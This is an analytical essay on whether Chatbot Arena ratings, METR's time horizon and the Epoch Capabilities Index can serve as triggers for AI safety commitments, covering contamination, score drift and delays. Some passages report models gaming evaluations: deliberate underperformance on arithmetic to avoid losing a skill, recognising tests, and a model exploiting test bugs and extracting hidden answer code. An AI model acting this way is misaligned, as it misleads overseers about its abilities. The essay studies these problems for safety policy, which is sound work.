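When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement listed a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). That score put it second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed the score belonged to the model they could download. When they tried that model, they noticed it lacked the leaderboard version's chatty, emoji-filled style.

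On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the version Meta had actually released, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

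Meta had openly labelled its customised model "experimental", and voters did like it, but the public got a different model from the one that was scored. For models listed before release, Arena now requires the developer to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and it removes the model if they turn out to differ.

Arena's operators already knew how much style could affect ratings. When they adjusted for the length and formatting of answers in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. This is a basic weakness in a safety trigger, because headings and emoji can raise a model's score without making the model more dangerous.

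### Leaked test questions

If an ordinary benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, the model may reproduce memorized answers to questions it couldn't otherwise solve. Arena largely avoids this problem because its prompts keep changing.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct way to catch this. In November, researchers gave four publicly available models some solved examples and a benchmark question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then produced other questions from the same test, complete with the official answers and, in one case, a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, one of the tests in METR's template for developers behind the frontier, while a comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9%.

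The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is probably too harsh, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of those questions without the leak, but its original score was unreliable too.

Leaked test questions may distort rankings less than scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places, probably because the models had all had similar exposure to the tests. But these were older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and the ERNIE result shows that a ranking can change a great deal when one model has had far more exposure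 to a test than its rivals.

Filtering out exact copies isn't enough either. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose makers had tried hard to remove duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such rewordings raised accuracy on one reasoning test by up to 22 points but had no effect on a comparison test.

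A test checked by hand can also fail. OpenAI had experienced engineers select the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and it used the results to help track capabilities covered by its safety policy. It abandoned the test in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce official solutions or exact details of some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including many automatic checks that rejected correct answers.

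Those flaws made about 82 of the 500 tasks very hard or impossible to pass as written, so a model that had memorised none of the answers could hardly score much above 84%. A very capable model might therefore have failed to reach a trigger set at 85%, while a weaker one that remembered the answers might have reached it. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best models' scores on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A commitment that named either test would have needed a new test within a couple of years.

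*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the useful information in an old test lies in the few questions that are still hard and haven't leaked. A trigger could depend on those questions alone, but the score would be noisier because there are so few of them. Leaks also give a developer an excuse if its model scores above a trigger that imposes burdensome commitments, since it can blame memorised answers whether or not they caused the score.

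### When a low score pays

When a high score would trigger an expensive safeguard, developers can use many of the same methods to lower their scores. A developer that tests 27 equally good variants can release the one with the worst score, which will be about two standard errors below that variant's true rating.

A developer can also avoid a public score by keeping a model away from the publisher altogether, which is normal and legitimate under Arena's rules. Arena doesn't list models that only a developer's own staff can use, and developers do have stronger models than they release. It also doesn't publish the scores of private variants that are never released.

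A model's score also depends on its settings. Many models can spend more or less effort on an answer, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists some entries with the effort level in brackets, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max). The developer may also choose the standing instructions its model receives on the site. Voters have tended to reward long, well-formatted answers, so a model told to be brief would probably lose votes even though its knowledge was unchanged.

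Poor elicitation is harder to distinguish from honest testing. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares results for the same small model after different amounts of further training, with no test questions in the training data. The model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after 15,000 examples and 61.2% after 1.2 million. Some of the difference must be new skill, and some may be skill that the model already had but used badly. A developer that stopped at 15,000 examples could truthfully report 42.5%, even though anyone with the weights and enough good examples could get much better performance from the model.

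A model may also do worse because it recognises that it is being tested. There is good evidence that models recognise tests. While solving one SWE-bench task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned what appeared to be secret grading rules, which nobody had given it, on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. However, both models were using what they knew to try to pass.

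Most evidence that models will deliberately fail tests comes from contrived experiments. In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got many more arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. This setup is much like an automatic trigger whose consequences fall on the model. The experiment didn't measure how often models do this in ordinary tests, but it does mean that a score can be too low even if the developer has done its best.

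Arena also argues, in its own favour, that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's latest funding. Arena has begun to rank models on alignment too, for example on whether they falsely claim to have finished a task. Requests from real users should be harder to recognise as tests than benchmark questions. But the answers usually come from the developer's own servers, so the developer may well be able to tell which requests come from Arena, even if the model can't.

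### Which direction an outsider can detect

An outside publisher has a much better chance of detecting a score that is too high, because it can write new questions and see whether the model still does well. For example, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of a set of programming tasks but only 68.0% of slightly altered versions. The altered tasks may have been a little harder, but a drop of nearly 16 points is a good reason to investigate.

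These checks can miss models that have trained on the test. Xiao and Cheng compared results on original and reworded questions, and caught six of eight models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test. They caught none of the eight that had trained on the reworded version. They began to catch those only after adding a third set of newly written questions.

A score that is too low leaves less evidence of the error than one that is too high, because a weak model, a badly prompted one and one that is holding back can all give the same wrong answer. If the publisher puts more effort into elicitation and the model then does well on new questions, the earlier score was too low. If the model still does badly, the publisher has learned little, because someone more skilled might get better results. Arena doesn't attempt any of this and only collects votes on whatever the developer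 supplies.

When a model has been released, outsiders can check whether the developer entered the same version on the leaderboard. Ordinary users did this with Llama 4, and they could have done the same if Meta had entered a weaker version. They can't do this for an unreleased model because they have no public version to compare with the entry.

A high score on fresh questions is good evidence that a model has an ability, so it can reasonably trigger a safeguard or a closer look. Developers should still run their own tests when a model scores low.

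Publicity offers some protection. A developer that held down its Arena score to avoid a safeguard would also give up a high place on a list that its customers read, so it has more to lose by doing this on a famous leaderboard than on an obscure safety test. This protection covers only models that the developer wants to sell, not those it keeps for its own research.

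## METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is more closely connected to danger than Chatbot Arena's measure of which answers people prefer. It estimates how hard a task an AI agent can finish, where an agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. Difficulty is measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours.

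METR does not require any action at any particular time horizon, but the measure has still influenced politics. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's chart with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including calls by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### From timed tasks to one number

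METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes the figures, describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people usually attempt each task, but 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

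METR first adjusts the model's tools and instructions on a separate, smaller set of tasks to get its best performance. The model then attempts every task in the main set six times, and people review suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

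The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

The difference can be large. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These values imply that β was about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by a little over 40%.

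A commitment would have to specify either the 50% or the 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a guide to the figures, recommends the 80% horizon for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. An attacker who can keep trying may accept a much lower success rate, so for hacking even the 50% horizon could understate the danger. But retrying doesn't always help. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

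The horizon also applies mainly to software tasks. METR (2026) reported similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. A trigger based on the horizon is therefore much better suited to hacking or automated AI research than to Karnofsky's weapons adviser.

Even in software, the tasks are tidier than most real work, and the people whom METR times have no more context than a new employee would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR hadn't measured those models. But if the horizon exaggerates practical ability, a trigger tied to it will tend to take effect too early.

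### A doubling every few months

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), found faster recent progress, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

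*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's estimate from November 2026 is about 3.6 months. By then, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Doubling the time horizon doesn't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a problem for comparisons with older models, but less of one for a trigger set at many hours, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

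### Too few long tasks

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The suite contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. With so few long tasks, a handful of results determines where the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves nearly all of them, we can conclude only that its horizon is longer than those tasks. Estimates were already imprecise before Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. In a progress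 report for February, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, although it had doubled the number of long tasks only the month before.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. Timing four people on each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 8,000 hours, about four years of one person's full-time work, even if every attempt succeeded. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicts that building and timing tasks will get exponentially harder while the results become less informative, partly because few jobs that long are fully self-contained.

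The small number of tasks also makes the metric easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude models did poorly on tasks of two to four hours perhaps because Anthropic avoided training them on cybersecurity. If so, a developer could change its published horizon considerably by choosing which subjects to train on.

Cheating by the models caused a bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the tests and broke the tasks' rules more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

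| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is reasonable for research, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. The rule is awkward in a safety trigger because a model that cheats more gets a lower score, even on tasks it could have solved honestly.

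On 20 November, METR published a broader set of tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a working week on automatically scored tasks and still be poor at judging what research is worth doing, which matters if the danger in question is automated AI research.

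### Scores that change afterwards

When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it also revised the scores of models it had already measured. GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5 would not have met a three-hour trigger in August 2025 but would have met it five months later.

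METR considers the new suite an improvement and notes that most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals. But it recalculated the scores of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. A commitment could avoid this measurement drift by naming one version of the suite, but it would still depend on that version after the version saturated. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March, and a commitment would presumably have to allow for such corrections.

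In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizon estimates were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the estimates by 28% to 47%. METR's data are therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to whether a model has reached a particular horizon, such as 11 hours. A trigger needs both the rate of improvement and the current horizon, since it has to allow for the lag.

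### How late the figure arrives

A horizon evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks, and often it takes longer for a figure to appear:

| Model | First internal use | Release | METR's figure | Delay after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | 5 February 2026 | 20 February | 15 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unknown | 19 February 2026 | 15 April | 55 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version by February or March | 7 April 2026 | 8 May | 31 days |

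METR published GPT-5's time horizon in the same week the model came out, so a delay isn't inevitable. But METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every important release. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

When Metavert checked on 6 October, the last logged update was still that of 8 May. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' horizon would have grown about 2.6-fold between those dates, but a developer whose commitment depended on it would have had no new number to act on. METR continued to test models during this period. For example, it had ten business days to examine Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but it used five other tasks and said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026).

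Counting from the release date also leaves out the time when only the developer has the model. The post *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR measured a version of Mythos Preview from February or March, not the one Anthropic launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two on some hacking tests. The post's author had predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours based on the launch version's scores on other benchmarks. So the figure published in May described a version between five weeks and three months old, and Anthropic already had a better one.

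METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, so a model that stays inside the company never gets one. This matters because internal models can already do some of what commitments are supposed to address, such as speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) recounts in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models made their work about 12 times faster.

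METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that AI capabilities at the company had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, as measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. The public chart labels internal models with names like "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", so readers such as dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had to guess what they were. Anthropic's concern is serious, since publishing how a company makes progress could speed up the race. But a trigger needs only a score, which would probably reveal much less than the redacted material.

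### A trigger at 11 hours

Suppose a safeguard has to be working before any model's 50% horizon reaches 40 hours. Assume horizons double every four months, the figure is published six weeks after the real change, and the safeguard takes six months to build. The total lag is then 7.5 months, during which the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(7.5/4), or about 3.7, so the trigger has to be near 11 hours.

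Using METR's original seven-month doubling time would put the trigger at 19 hours, which is too high if progress is faster than that. If developers use their best models internally for two months before releasing them, and the danger begins with that use, the lag is 9.5 months and the trigger falls below 8 hours. If the safeguard is already built, the lag is only the six weeks and the trigger could be as high as 31 hours. But METR's suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so it couldn't have shown when a model reached 31.

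Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, includes both the trigger and the danger level. If its true time horizon was 8.5 hours, the developer would have had more than a month before it needed to start building the safeguard, but if it was 55 hours, the model would already have been dangerous for nearly two months. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress, longer than the lag the trigger was supposed to allow for.

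The commitment therefore has to specify which part of the interval counts. Applied to METR's published figures, an 11-hour trigger gives very different dates:

| What must reach 11 hours | First model to do so | Date of METR's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | Claude Opus 4.5, at 21 hours | 19 December 2025 |
| Best estimate | Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours | 20 February 2026 |
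| Lower end of the interval | None, as Mythos Preview reached only 8.5 hours | None by 8 May 2026 |

If the safeguard took six months to build, it would have been ready in June 2026 under the upper-end rule and in August under the best-estimate rule. Under the lower-end rule, work could not have started before October, because METR's page had no new figures until then. June or August would have been soon enough only if no model had actually reached 40 hours by then. The November update shows models with time horizons of about a working week, so both dates would probably have been early enough. But if the prediction of 40.3 hours for the launch version of Mythos Preview was right, both were too late.

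The upper-end rule is the safest of the three but also the most prone to false alarms. It would have been triggered by Opus 4.5 when the model's best estimate was just under five hours. A month later, the enlarged suite reduced the upper end from 21 hours to 12, even though the best estimate rose slightly. A rule this sensitive is better suited to a review threshold than to an automatic trigger. It would also give developers a reason to help METR build more long tasks, since narrower intervals would mean fewer false alarms.

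## The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's time horizon became imprecise once the best models could finish nearly all of its long tasks. Most benchmarks lose precision in the same way, often within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can add harder tests as older ones saturate. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the method and two of its staff helped write the paper, but Epoch owns the index and does not attach safeguards to any score.

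### Comparing models that took different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and the model's expected score on it is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

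Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. Two models should then score as follows:

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 73% | 27% |
| B | 150 | 88% | 50% |

Now suppose A has taken only the easy test and B only the hard one. The raw scores, 73% and 50%, make A look better. Turning the formula round gives the capability behind a score p:

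C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α.

A's capability is 130 + 10 = 140 and B's is 150 + 0 = 150, so B is ahead. This comparison depends on the second test being 20 points harder, which Epoch infers from other models that have taken both. In practice, a program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. If a later estimate puts the hard test's difficulty at 147 instead of 150, B's estimated capability also falls by three points, even though B's answers haven't changed.

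### A scale that moves

As with Arena's ratings, only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, since doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes would leave the predictions the same. Epoch sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 160 is therefore half as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch says it may revisit these anchors.

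Even with the anchors in place, new models and new test results can shift old scores, because Epoch fits all the data jointly. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that this can happen to models whose own data are the same as before. Two sets of figures from Epoch AI and Epoch AI, about six months apart, show the size of the movements, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Model | December 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
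| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) | 153.4 (150.9 to 160.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0) | 153.8 (151.2 to 160.3) |

A trigger set at 153.5 would have applied to Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.2 in December, with the reverse true by the summer. The models had not changed, but the December scores come from a slightly different selection of data, and Epoch may have added results for both models in between. The changes in score are small and well within the intervals, and matter only because a trigger depends on a single value.

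A rule based on a model's rank would be even less stable. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 to 160. In Epoch's later figures, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again by 0.3 points. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

A commitment could treat a model's first published score as final, or it could freeze the tests' difficulties and slopes and place each new model on that fixed scale, much as Epoch does when it calculates scores for single subjects. The frozen tests would eventually saturate, though, and the commitment would need a new set. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* already provides for changes to the index. It uses the latest official scores, but if their meaning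 changes, the person settling the bets may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. A safety commitment would also need someone who could adjust the scores, but it could hardly allow that person to declare the result ambiguous.

### Which models get a score

Epoch can score new models quickly. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and had a score before the end of the month. But Epoch requires at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%, so a model that exceeded 90% on all but three benchmarks would have no score until Epoch found harder ones.

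Epoch also depends on access to the models it scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5's more capable relative, because Anthropic didn't release it to the public. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 on a similar composite index, the model's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks to an older model. An outside score can therefore understate what someone could do with the model if they stole the weights and removed the safeguards.

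Combining many tests gives some protection against gaming, since training on one benchmark raises the index less than that benchmark's own score. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, so a developer can't choose only its best results. Epoch acknowledges that developers can still train towards popular benchmarks, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively.

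### Level or rate of change

Epoch's best-known finding from the index is that the highest score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before it, at 15.5 points a year compared with about 8.3. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The finding rests on the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to their scores and used the data to estimate where the lines met. When it repeated the analysis on resampled data, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its estimated date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines usually fitted better than one, but Epoch AI didn't test a smooth curve, so progress may have been speeding up gradually.

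The pace matters even for a trigger based on level. The index rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, so the allowance for lag is a subtraction. If r is the yearly rise, L the lag in years and D now the dangerous level, the trigger must satisfy

T ≤ D − rL.

Suppose the danger begins at 170 and the safeguard takes nine months, including the wait for the score. At 15.5 points a year, the trigger has to be at about 158. A trigger based on the old rate of 8.3 points a year would be at about 164, and work would start roughly four months too late. If the pace doubled again, to 31 points a year, the trigger would have to be below 147, a level GPT-5 has already passed.

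A trigger could instead use the index's rate of increase, for example a doubling of the yearly rise. Nobody would then have to decide which score is dangerous, and the trigger would address the concern that AI systems will speed up AI research. But steady progress at 15.5 points a year would never set it off, however capable the models became.

Rates are also harder to measure than levels. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. In simulations with no change of pace, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, they estimated that the pace rose 1.95 times in 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detection. An automatic trigger set at that threshold would have missed one of the largest changes in the record, even though the shortfall was far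 smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate, as a review threshold would.

A forum post, *General capability*, makes a more basic objection by comparing the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If the size of a point depends on the statistical model, so does any change in points per year. This problem matters less for a sudden jump between neighbouring AI models than for a comparison across four years.

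### Anthropic's version and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used a rate of change to help judge one of its own models. Its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a dramatic acceleration, and the company wanted to know whether Claude Mythos Preview was a sign of one. It took Epoch's method and added its own tests. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the model's safety report, gives the details of this internal version:

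| | Epoch's index | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Who calculates it | Epoch | Anthropic |
| Benchmarks | 41, on a published list | Hundreds, mostly internal |
| Models | About 200 | About 300, mostly from Epoch's data |
| Anthropic's unreleased models | Usually missing | Included |

The internal and public scales aren't comparable, because few models have been run on both sets of tests. Anthropic corrected its safety report, *System Card* (2026), a day after publishing it, renaming its version of the index so that readers wouldn't confuse it with the public leaderboard.

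Anthropic's scores had followed a straight line until Mythos Preview, which was well above it. How much the line bent depended on where the company placed the break:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

A rule that acted automatically at a ratio of two would have taken effect only in the second case. Anthropic instead investigated the cause. It interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the research were sensitive.

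In an informal survey, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall speed of progress, since experiments also need computing power, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much help. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that a true fourfold gain would speed progress up by about 1.75 times, much closer to the twofold limit. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, but *Claude Mythos Preview*, another reference page on the report, notes that the company was less confident of this than ever before.

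Outside analysts had to work from a published chart. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from it that scores rose about eight points in the two months after Opus 4.6, a gain that would previously have taken six months. The larger figure in its title comes from the 4.28 ratio, which depends heavily on one new model. The post suggests that Anthropic may just have trained a bigger model, and concludes that the jump was probably an outlier. Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result, though the post identifies a probable error in his conversion.

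Mythos Preview was nearly six points above the old trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only about one point above it. This is consistent with Mythos Preview being an outlier, but Opus 4.7 was a less capable model, so its score couldn't show how fast Anthropic's best models were improving. METR found in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the faster pace was more than a single jump.

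The internal version is useful because it covers unreleased models and Anthropic can calculate it without waiting for anyone. But Anthropic also chose the tests, ran them, placed the break and explained the result. An external publisher given the same scores could at least have committed in advance to a method for placing the break.

### General capability and particular dangers

The main objection to using any general index as a safety trigger is that it does not measure any of the dangers directly. The 38 benchmarks in the paper by Ho and colleagues include exams, mathematics, programming, common sense and guessing where a photograph was taken. None tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, and only one, Cybench, is specifically about hacking. The objection also applies to pretraining loss, the general measure that OpenAI has since proposed.

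Defenders of the index can reply, with good evidence, that abilities tend to rise together. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability scores and METR's time horizons on about 60% of the models that had both. On the remaining models, the scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The index also explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

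These correlations are less reassuring than they look. The index is calculated partly from the benchmark results it then predicts, and almost any two measures of AI rise together when the comparison runs from old, weak models to new, strong ones. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards needs to know, more specifically, how much two models with similar general scores can differ in one dangerous skill.

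A model's performance on a particular test can differ noticeably from what its general score predicts. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on the photograph test, while some Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly on biological data could therefore be dangerous and remain far below any trigger based on the general score.

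Epoch has built a separate index for hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this required 34 additional benchmarks, because the general index contained almost none on the subject. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the new index puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests that both models had nearly saturated. That early version has a hacking score but no general one, so a trigger based on the general index couldn't have responded to it.

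A narrower index still doesn't measure the danger exactly. Most of its tests measure how well a model exploits known software weaknesses, which Mythos Preview did much better than its predecessors. Epoch found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering weaknesses. Companies reported far more of them after its release, but they were also spending far more on the search. Epoch also scales the domain scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can show a sudden jump in hacking ability but not whether hacking is improving faster than other capabilities in the long run.

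The evidence is thinner in biology. Anthropic's trial of help with virology protocols found an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, so the model with the higher general score was also more useful there. But this compares only two models from one company, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that improving written advice may not improve results at the bench.

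General capability is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding when to run expensive, specific tests, but it does not reliably predict their results. A commitment could require hacking and biology tests whenever a model scores, say, five points above the last model that passed them. It would need a separate condition for specialised models, like the one in METR's template for models trained on biological data. The biology results would have to come from a source other than Epoch, whose separate indices cover only mathematics, software engineering and hacking.

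## Numerical triggers in the EU AI Act and American law

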